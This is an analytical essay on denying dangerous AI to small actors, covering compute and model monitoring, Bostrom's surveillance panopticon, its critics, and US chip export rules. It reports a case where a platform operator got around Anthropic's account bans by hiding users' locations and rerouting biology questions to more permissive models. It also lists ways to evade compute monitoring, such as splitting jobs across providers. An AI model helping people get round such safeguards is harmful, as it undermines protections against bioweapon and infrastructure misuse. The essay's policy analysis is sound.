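# Surveillance and concentrated power as the price of keeping dangerous AI from small actors

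## What denial means and how reliable it would have to be

Denial, also called nonproliferation, means preventing an actor from obtaining or building artificial intelligence (AI) that could do catastrophic harm. It mostly concerns small actors: people, groups or firms without the resources of a state or a leading AI company. The main alternative is outmatching, which means accepting that attackers will have capable AI and relying on defenders who have better AI and stronger protections. Most people who write about the subject want some of each, but the two approaches call for different measures. Denial requires someone to monitor and restrict the means of making and using AI, while outmatching requires many people to fix many weak points, preferably before anyone attacks them.

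Five people with some money, ordinary technical skill and a wish to do great harm might want to break into the control system of a city's waterworks or make a virus spread more easily. They lack the expertise for either and hope an AI model will supply it. They could open an account with a company that hosts a model, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters (the "weights") so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. With more effort, they could buy stolen weights or find a researcher willing to train a model for them. Denial has to close all of these routes. Outmatching leaves some of them open and puts the effort into securing the waterworks' software or, for the virus, into vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

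The waterworks half of the example is no longer very hypothetical. Constantin (2026), in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, reports that Switzerland has confirmed five attacks by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Three targeted infrastructure operators, and two succeeded. The official response relied purely on outmatching. The national cyber security centre wants critical patches installed within 24 hours, because an agent cannot get into a system that has no flaw. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, describes tests in which the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them built a complete plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, and the best open-weight model, which anyone can already download, did so in 36.2 per cent. The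 gap between those figures gives a rough idea of how much capability denial could still withhold, though a plan in a test falls well short of a working attack.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner lays out the case for denial in five steps. AI is getting better at coding and science. At some point this will make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Enough people want to do such things that some will try. Society can't currently stop them reliably, and a single attack could kill thousands or millions. Therefore the only way to manage the risk is to keep such models out of general circulation. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, with its proposal for universal preventive surveillance, is a similar but more general and more drastic argument.

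Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, and the controls would have to become more invasive while working less well. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, starts from much the same fact, that the technology is cheap to copy, and concludes that the United States needs AI that detects and contains attacks as they happen. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader term, adaptation, for anything that reduces the expected harm once a capability has spread to a given extent. Toner would still accept some denial, for a year or two at a time, to give defenders a head start, so the disagreement is over denial that has to hold indefinitely.

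### What a denial system can watch

The authorities could monitor four things: chips; computing jobs and the data centres that run them; models and their users; and researchers and their ideas. Each would give them a different, partial view of the five people.

Chips are the easiest to count. They supply compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute detectable because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, and quantifiable because an inspector can measure what a chip is capable of. Very few companies make these chips, so records of sale and location could show who owns a large cluster and roughly where it is, but not what it computes. The five people do not need a large cluster if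 somebody else has already done the training, and Toner regards export controls as useless against a person who stacks eight chips in a basement.

Computing jobs are easier to observe. Cloud companies already record, for billing, which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who disguise their work. Electricity use and heat can reveal a large undeclared site, though a climate simulation may look much the same from outside. Customers can also hide a large job by splitting it among providers that do not share records. Training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which a developer could in theory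 have divided into 58 jobs of 10²² each.

Running a finished model (inference) leaves a different trace from training it, because a cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic. An observer might learn from this traffic that a model is answering questions, but not that one of the questions concerned a virus. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) groups the ways around compute-based monitoring: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised training and open weights. Large data centres remain visible despite these methods, but they matter less to a group like the five people.

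Detecting purpose, or something close to it, requires watching models and their users. A company that hosts a model can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, adds measures that keep a model under its host's control, including securing the weights against theft, limiting access to certain users and restricting open release.

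*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case that shows the limits of denial. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, which a military research institute was to host, would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways relevant to its transmission and evasion of immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised their location and used zero data retention, which means the provider stores neither what users send nor what the model answers. Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator returned within days, then modified the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

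These were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, consulted the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who thought it impossible to determine from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. To judge that, one would want the researchers' publications, funding and institutional affiliations, as well as evidence about the country. So a provider that had the text still could not determine intent from it, and Anthropic concludes that it should offer the most powerful biological capabilities only through trusted-user programmes, which means knowing more about the person.

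When people run an open-weight model themselves, its developer cannot see even the text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once the public has downloaded a model, no one can recall every copy. It estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones.

The remaining targets for denial are researchers and their ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of people relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for inspectors to interview them and auditors to sit beside them. But testing ideas can take little equipment. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models required less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Monitoring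 people can reveal suspicious hiring, odd experiments and a paper trail, but it will probably miss a good idea that one person tests on a small machine. AI systems that do research would be easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers.

### The reliability arithmetic

Suppose that each attempt to obtain dangerous AI slips through the controls with probability q, and that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one does not affect the odds of the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

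1 − (1 − q)^n.

If there are 100 attempts a year for ten years, then n = 1,000. The 100 is an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. To keep the total chance of a success below 10 per cent, (1 − q)^1,000 must be above 0.9, so q must be below about 0.000105. The controls would therefore have to stop about 99.99 per cent of attempts, missing no more than roughly one in 9,500.

| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
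|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% | under 0.01% |

If there are 100 attempts a year, a system that stops 999 in every 1,000 will more likely than not let at least one through over the decade. With ten attempts a year, the same system would be just about reliable enough. The reliability required therefore depends heavily on how many people try, which is what denial's supporters and critics know least about.

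Stopping 99.99 per cent of attempts may be possible. Two screens that each miss one attempt in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand, provided that they fail for unrelated reasons and that every attempt has to pass both. But someone running an open-weight model on a private computer goes through neither. Tighter screens also flag more innocent people. If a provider checks a million harmless users and wrongly flags one in a hundred, investigators have 10,000 of them to look into, against perhaps 100 real attempts in the year. Somebody has to read what those people wrote or find out who they are, so a demand for reliability becomes a demand for surveillance.

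Obtaining the AI is also only the start of an attack. Let s be the chance that a group which gets through the controls goes on to cause a catastrophe, rather than bungling the attack or being stopped by a defence. The formula then uses q × s in place of q. If s is one in ten, the controls have to stop only about 99.9 per cent of groups. If there is no denial, q is 1, and bungling and defence have to stop 99.99 per cent. Outmatching therefore has to meet the same standard, and its supporters need to explain how s gets that small.

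Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, outline a partial defence against pathogens. An attacker still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment and master practical skills that no text conveys, and governments can tighten controls on all of those steps now. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic because biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. This may be the most important factual disagreement between the two camps, and it is at least as much about biology as about AI.

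Real attempts are not independent. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the spread of a withheld capability by giving each kind of actor several routes to a substitute, such as theft, a foreign release or access through an intermediary. The wait ends when the first route opens, so every extra route shortens it. Commey notes that the model's independence assumption rules out common shocks, which are the greatest danger to a denial system. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Over ten years that comes to 9.6 per cent, nearly the whole allowance, before counting any of the 1,000 attempts. To keep the overall risk under 10 per cent, the controls would then have to hold the chance of missing each attempt to about one in 200,000.

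The same problem is common on a smaller scale. The platform in the chikungunya case solved the access problem once for dozens of customers. Its operator also learned from each refusal, so the tenth attempt presumably had better odds than the first. Dependence between attempts can also make the overall risk look smaller than it is. If all 1,000 attempts succeed or fail together, the chance of any success is only q, but a success then means 1,000 groups have dangerous AI. The formula is best read as a guide to the order of magnitude.

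The requirement is much looser if society can survive a successful attack. If it can survive one but not two, keeping the chance of two or more below 10 per cent takes a stopping rate of about 99.95 per cent, which allows five times as many misses. If it can survive five but not six, 99.7 per cent is enough. Society can often recover from cyberattacks, since a city can restore its waterworks and engineers elsewhere can patch the same flaw, but it might not recover from even one engineered pandemic. Any claim about how reliable denial must be therefore depends on a view about which harms are recoverable.

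### The costs on each side

Denial can fail to keep dangerous AI from every small actor, so that the catastrophe happens anyway. It can restrict liberty, mostly that of people who were never going to hurt anyone. It also invites capture, in which the people who run the control system use it to entrench their own power. The one big risk of outmatching is that some attacks get past the defenders.

Controls also keep out honest people, which makes leaks worse than they first appear. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders take 1.43. On those assumed numbers, withholding gives the attackers a lead of about four and a half months. This result does not apply to the five people, because opportunists with hardly any other way to get the capability gain almost all of it from an open release.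 Denial therefore has the most effect on the small actors it mainly targets.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect denial to require increasing restrictions on liberty. They argue that serious enforcement would mean restricting open-weight models and even paid access to hosted ones, with licences that give a government continuing authority over what developers may release. They want proponents to say in advance where they would stop, which seems a fair request. They also object that denial "relies on a single chokepoint", so one breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undo it.

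Barnett and Scher use one table to rate several possible futures for the risk of misuse by malicious actors and the risk of "bad lock-in", such as a stable global dictatorship. A US government project that takes control of AI rates low on misuse and high on lock-in. A world of light regulation rates high on misuse and medium on lock-in. An international halt, which their institute favours, rates low on misuse and medium on lock-in. These ratings are judgements, and readers with other politics would assign them differently. But even a lightly regulated world risks concentrated power, since a company or a government can accumulate it without any denial system.

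### Who sees and who decides

Denial raises two separate fears, surveillance and concentration of power, which its critics often conflate. Surveillance concerns who can find out what people compute, ask or study, while concentration of power concerns who can refuse a chip, close an account, forbid a release or stop a project. Heim and colleagues similarly separate visibility into AI development from the power to allocate compute and enforce rules, and they list leaks of private information and abuse of centralised control as distinct harms.

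Surveillance and concentrated power can each occur without the other. Cloud companies hold revealing records about their customers today, but the records are spread across many rival firms and no single body can act on all of them, so there is a fair amount of surveillance with little concentration of power. Conversely, a chip might need a digital licence that is renewed periodically, and slow down or stop when the licence lapses. The issuer could then shut the chip's owner down without knowing anything about what the owner does with it. Ansari considers the main objection to such remote disablement political, because it would create a single point of leverage that many states would find unacceptable. An emergency decree banning a model's release also concentrates power without requiring anyone to read private messages.

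Protecting privacy and limiting the power to deny a computation require different remedies. Techniques that let an inspector verify a computation without seeing its contents protect privacy, but they do not restrain an inspector who abuses the power to refuse. To limit that power, Heim and colleagues describe a scheme in which several parties share cryptographic control over a risky training run, so that none of them can start it alone. This divides the decision but does not reduce what the parties see, and may well increase it, because each of them will want enough information to vote.

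## Bostrom's proposal for universal preventive surveillance

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, asks how a civilisation could survive a technology that let almost anyone commit mass murder. AI is only one of the technologies Bostrom has in mind. The paper describes a surveillance system, with a camera and a microphone around every person's neck, that might come close to stopping 99.99 per cent of attempts. It is not a plan to build such a system, though it is easy to mistake for one.

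### The urn and the easy nukes

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention that can't be put back once drawn. White balls are beneficial, grey ones do moderate harm or are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

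In the main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that an atomic bomb can be made from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both difficult and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. But Szilard could not have known beforehand that a bomb would be so hard to make.

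Szilard could try to keep the secret, but persuading other physicists to stop publishing would mean telling them why. The US government could ban nuclear physics and close the university departments, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was. Some would work it out, and scientists abroad would discover the secret independently. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might respond to the destruction of a few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, paying informants, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for possession. In the pessimistic scenario, society breaks up into warring factions, and the bombing ends only when nobody is left who can build a bomb from the ruins.

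### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines this condition by three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a harmful act before anyone carries it out. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that over 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
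- The world has limited capacity for global governance, and so no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza, though well short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because a disaster of that size would already outweigh many reasonable objections to drastic measures.

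Civilisation could be vulnerable in four ways.

| Type | Bostrom's illustration | How the devastation comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that members of the apocalyptic residual bring it about |
| Type-2a | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe | A few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do enormous harm |
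| Type-2b | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three | A great many ordinary actors each gain from doing a little damage |
| Type-0 | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | Responsible, well-coordinated people go ahead with something whose danger they have missed |

Small actors matter most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, and a Type-1 technology need not be as easy to make as a bomb built in a kitchen. Bostrom considers a semi-skilled team of five that works for a year. If the team can make only one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities would probably escape destruction, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If it can instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to last only a few years.

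### Why milder remedies fall short

Bostrom sees four possible routes to stabilising a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance.

Stopping technological development altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention worldwide, which Bostrom regards as unrealistic and as an existential catastrophe in itself. Selective restraint is more promising. For example, it makes sense to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. Bostrom calls the general strategy "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first or soon after. Toner's case for denying access for a year or two, to give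 defenders a head start, follows the same logic. Such a delay cannot help, however, if destruction permanently keeps its advantage over defence.

More specific countermeasures have gaps too. Censorship doesn't stop other people from rediscovering an idea. Controls on materials work for uranium but not for something as common as glass. And the threat of punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die.

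Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy things (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate is low because we don't know how many such people a catastrophe would require. A doomsday virus might need only one, while city-destroying bombs might need hundreds. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude for the number required as about equally likely, so the risk grows with the logarithm of the number of people in the residual.

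Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, though Bostrom thinks the true share is plausibly higher. That makes about 8,000 people worldwide, and log₁₀ 8,000 is 3.9. Halving the number to 4,000 lowers the logarithm to 3.6, so the risk falls by 0.3/3.9, or just under 8 per cent.

The same calculation explains why Bostrom calls for such effective policing. Stopping 99 per cent of those 8,000 people leaves 80 and cuts the risk by about half. Stopping 99.9 per cent leaves eight and cuts it by about three quarters. The risk almost disappears only at around 99.99 per cent, when fewer than one person is left on average. But by this calculation, partial measures are also more useful than the halving example suggests, since each tenfold reduction in the number of people removes about a quarter of the original risk. A programme that stopped nine in ten would be well worth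 having if its drawbacks were small.

Bostrom makes one exception for motives. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening the staff of those laboratories could then make a real difference for several years.

### The high-tech panopticon

That leaves policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom sketches a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed around the clock. A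 "freedom officer" there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

Bostrom estimates that monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He does not break that figure down into devices, data, computing and staff. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, it amounts to about $1.1 trillion a year. That was slightly more than 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates, and less than 1 per cent only after adjustment for lower prices in poorer countries. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly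 eliminating many kinds of crime.

Staffing looks like the weakest part of the proposal. If the software flagged each wearer once a month and an officer spent ten minutes on each alert, the world would need more than eight million full-time officers. Better software would reduce that number, but strict screening produces many false alarms.

Bostrom's proposal includes safeguards. The software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, while both AI and human overseers watch the officers. In one variant, a random panel of 100 citizens sees the anonymised footage, and the authorities get the full version only if at least ten panel members think it warrants investigation. A more ambitious safeguard, "structured transparency", would require several independent parties to give permission before the system could operate, and would show each decision-maker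 only the information needed for a particular decision.

Bostrom names serious dangers. Despots could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion. An intolerant majority could impose its views on every part of life, and people who know that everything they do is recorded might become bland and guarded. Well-meaning people could build the system and lose control of it, or discover design flaws only after years of normal operation. Even if the system worked perfectly, people elsewhere might copy it without its democratic safeguards.

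Every country would also have to take part. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state without adequate controls would endanger everyone, and Bostrom compares a state that refused them on grounds of privacy to a failed state that harbours pirates. He therefore argues that the scheme would need global governance as well. For the purposes of his hypothesis, he notes, a single dominant superpower able to impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency would be enough, though that might matter a good deal to people in other countries.

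### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom's argument is conditional. If the urn contains a black ball of the right kind, then stabilising civilisation in general would require much more preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be "unreasonable", on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. He counts the possibility that it is true as a reason to build up those capacities, and weights that reason roughly in proportion to the probability. He explicitly does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against building them.

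The paper leans toward preparing before there is a clear warning. Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for one, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. One answer is to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to use it, but also suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis. For the near term, the paper recommends ordinary measures: background checks for some laboratory staff, better tracking of key biological materials, and tighter know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to establish who their customers are and report suspicious ones.

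Under Bostrom's definitions, a period of vulnerability ends when protective technology makes it reasonably affordable to prevent unacceptable damage. Supporters of outmatching who think vaccines, air filtration and secure software can reach that point in time can therefore accept his whole conditional argument without supporting freedom tags.

### Whether small actors are growing more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson replied to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Many people in technology were warning at the time that technologies such as guns, germs and hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. The post also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. Lethality rose faster than exponentially up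 to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that the trend already exists, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose concern is a sudden discovery. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of weapons drawn up in 1930. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

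But if past data cannot count against the hypothesis, it is unclear what could. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test it in the usual way, since it concerns every technology that might ever exist, and suggests that people judge it largely by intuitions from their own fields. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to reach capabilities that make its own destruction near-inevitable, even under today's loose governance. Hanson's warning that "bad cases make bad law" has some force here, because extreme but unlikely scenarios can support less governance as well as more, and it may be very hard to weigh one kind against the other.

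Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, agree with Bostrom that, among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. But a lone individual could hardly do so at present, and the members of a group would usually need to share the motive, which few ideologies could supply. The candidates are cults and extreme religious movements that want to destroy a corrupt world to make way for a better one, radical environmentalists who think the biosphere would be better off without people, and, in theory, philosophers who would end all life to end suffering. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a device for making earthquakes. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed thirteen people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing extinction or global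 collapse is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term.

That is reassuring about extinction but less so about Bostrom's lower threshold. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* distinguishes four aims such people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Success at any of them could meet the threshold, and in the easy nukes scenario each attacker needs to aim at only one city. AI may also weaken the argument from group motives, because a fanatic who can get an AI system to do the work of four colleagues no longer has to find four people who share the fanaticism.

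*Who would destroy the world?* (2016), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that error could pose an even greater threat than terror once dangerous technologies become widely accessible. If a million well-meaning users each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe by mistake, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 per cent. Police looking for plotters would miss these users. The panopticon monitors what people do as well as whom they threaten, so it might catch some of them, but only if its software could recognise a mistake that the expert making it had overlooked.

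### Whether surveillance would make the world safer

Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger policing and governance because he thinks they are already well known. Hanson objects that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look for new drawbacks too. His objection is fair, since much of Bostrom's paper is about benefits that people had supposedly overlooked.

The Foresight Institute's book chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* describes several drawbacks of a world surveillance system. A malicious individual could be among the people who run it, and may then have the whole system to use. Great power attracts those who want it most, and if good people get to the top anyway, they become targets for anyone who wants to replace or extort them. States that feared such a regime might also attack before it was complete, so an attempt to fix what Bostrom calls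 a Type-1 vulnerability could create a Type-2a one.

The chapter's alternative is a "multipolar active shield", a network of sensors and automated defences whose parts belong to different parties, are built not to trust one another and can jointly overpower any part that goes rogue. The shield divides the force itself, rather than permission to use one system, as Bostrom's structured transparency does. It does little to protect privacy. The chapter says people should be "aghast" at the degree of surveillance involved and defends the idea only as the least bad option if such surveillance cannot be stopped.

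Another objection is that surveillance would be aimed at the wrong danger. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilisation could collapse without a single black ball, because it has accumulated so many useful technologies that depend on one another. If a system needs all of its parts, and they fail independently, small risks add up as they do for attempts that slip past the controls. With 100 parts that each have a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance that the whole system fails that year is 9.5 per cent. In practice, failures also tend to happen together. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car manufacturers found that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigment from one factory, which had shut down.

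Such a case has no culprit for police to arrest, so Manheim thinks that neither preventive policing nor a narrower range of motives would reduce this risk, although limits on technology and effective global governance could. Manheim rightly regards the two hypotheses as compatible. But if everyone's safety depended on a worldwide monitoring system, that system would be one more part that must not fail.

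*The Adaptability Dividend* (2025), an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, goes further and calls the belief that advanced surveillance can create perfect security the "Minority Report Fallacy". It points to terrorist attacks in Boston and Paris that mass surveillance did not prevent. It argues that surveillance states are brittle because they prepare for known threats while attackers change their methods, and because a government that treats every citizen as a suspect will be bad at improvising. The essay recommends early warning systems and spare capacity in critical infrastructure instead.

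The attacks in Boston and Paris do not establish the essay's case, because a defender of the panopticon can reply that no programme of that period came close to putting a camera on every person. Bostrom's system would also only need to be reliable enough to avert devastation. The point about attackers who adapt is harder to answer, since the tag's software would have to recognise preparations for a weapon that no one had seen before. But open societies can also adapt too slowly. The essay cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as a triumph of open societies, and they were, but they arrived after the virus had killed well over a million people. The same speed would not be good enough against a pathogen built to kill billions.

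Nielsen calls the panopticon an extreme solution and is not at all sure that its benefits would outweigh its harms, but asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty rather than destroy it. Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about its users than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, and has done surprisingly little harm with it. Designers of surveillance systems have rarely faced outside oversight, competition or independent operators with different motives, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has tried. Nielsen calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with strong guarantees that it will preserve existing freedoms and be able to suppress catastrophic risks, but there is no design for it yet. The comparison with Apple also offers limited reassurance because, as Nielsen acknowledges, Apple has no power of life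 and death over its customers, while the panopticon's freedom officers could call on armed police.

### How well AI fits

Bostrom's own remarks about AI mostly concern powerful actors. He lists AI among the technologies that might give states an incentive to strike first. In a footnote, he describes a race to build superintelligence as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

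AI in the hands of small actors fits Type-1 less closely. An AI model would give the five people the knowledge that Szilard's insight provided in the story, but not the other things an attack requires. AI therefore opens a Type-1 vulnerability only in combination with something else that is both accessible and extremely destructive. An engineered pathogen could qualify. The attacks that Switzerland confirmed in 2026 came nowhere near killing 15 per cent of the world's population, and it is hard to see how even hundreds like them would.

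The ingredients of AI are also much less common, for now, than glass, metal and batteries. Training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that it is more like building a real nuclear weapon than an easy one. This favours controls on materials, which can be fairly unintrusive. The Foresight Institute points out that ordinary people have no private reason to traffic in uranium or do anything that resembles a nuclear test, so monitoring for either barely affects them. Similarly, inspectors can count large clusters of chips without reading anybody's messages.

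Kembery doubts that this will last. Much AI governance assumes that dangerous models need huge, expensive and visible clusters, which Kembery calls the "Big Compute" paradigm. Kembery's 2024 dissertation cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $100,000. Kembery acknowledges that progress could hit a ceiling. But the comparison with uranium fails for published weights anyway, because every bomb needs its own supply of uranium, while anyone can copy a finished model.

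As training gets cheaper, controls on materials have to extend to smaller clusters, then to single machines, and eventually to what people do on their own computers. At that point, the panopticon starts to look like the only system that would still work. Bostrom notes that its operators would not need to break encryption, because the tag would capture whatever appeared on the wearer's screen. That would include an open-weight model running on a private computer. But the 2019 design monitors people, and an AI agent can now work for days with nobody present, so a state that wanted to close this gap would also have to monitor the machines.

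## Tracking AI chips by law and by location

The United States already monitors some of these machines. Since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, and in 2026 officials, legislators and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, worked on ways to find out where exported chips are and who uses them. They were concerned with Chinese companies and armed forces rather than small actors, but a state that wanted to keep compute from the five people would need many of the same tools.

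### The conditions on a chip sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used to presume that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. It now decides case by case, but exporters must supply a good deal of information to qualify for that review.

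The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its own customers and guards its premises. If the buyer will rent the chips out over the internet, the exporter must list the intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, and confirm that no military or weapons programme will get access. The buyer must also agree not to pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS authorises it. A US laboratory with no stake in the sale tests a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application.

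So a rule about hardware already extends to customers and trained models. It also gives officials wide discretion. BIS may check the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate" and may disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". The law exempts such rules from the public consultation that federal agencies normally have to hold. Still, this is very light surveillance, since BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, all from companies.

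These conditions also depend on the buyer's honesty. The laboratory tests what a chip can do before it leaves the country, but the buyer supplies the list of remote users. If the chips were moved to another building a year later, the conditions would not reveal it unless BIS inspected the site.

### Renting instead of buying

A customer who rents chips over the internet doesn't need to import them. At the start of 2026, BIS did not count cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on 12 January, would let BIS license remote access as it licenses shipments. The bill's text, in Bill Sponsor's *Remote Access Security Act*, covers access by a "foreign person" through a network connection, including negligent access.

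The bill went to the Senate, but in November BIS issued its own rule without waiting for it to pass. The rule applies to chip sales. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Data centres that were already providing that much compute to such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

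BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds up the chips in linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing one large service among several buildings. This might not catch a customer who rents 700 chips from each of three unrelated companies.

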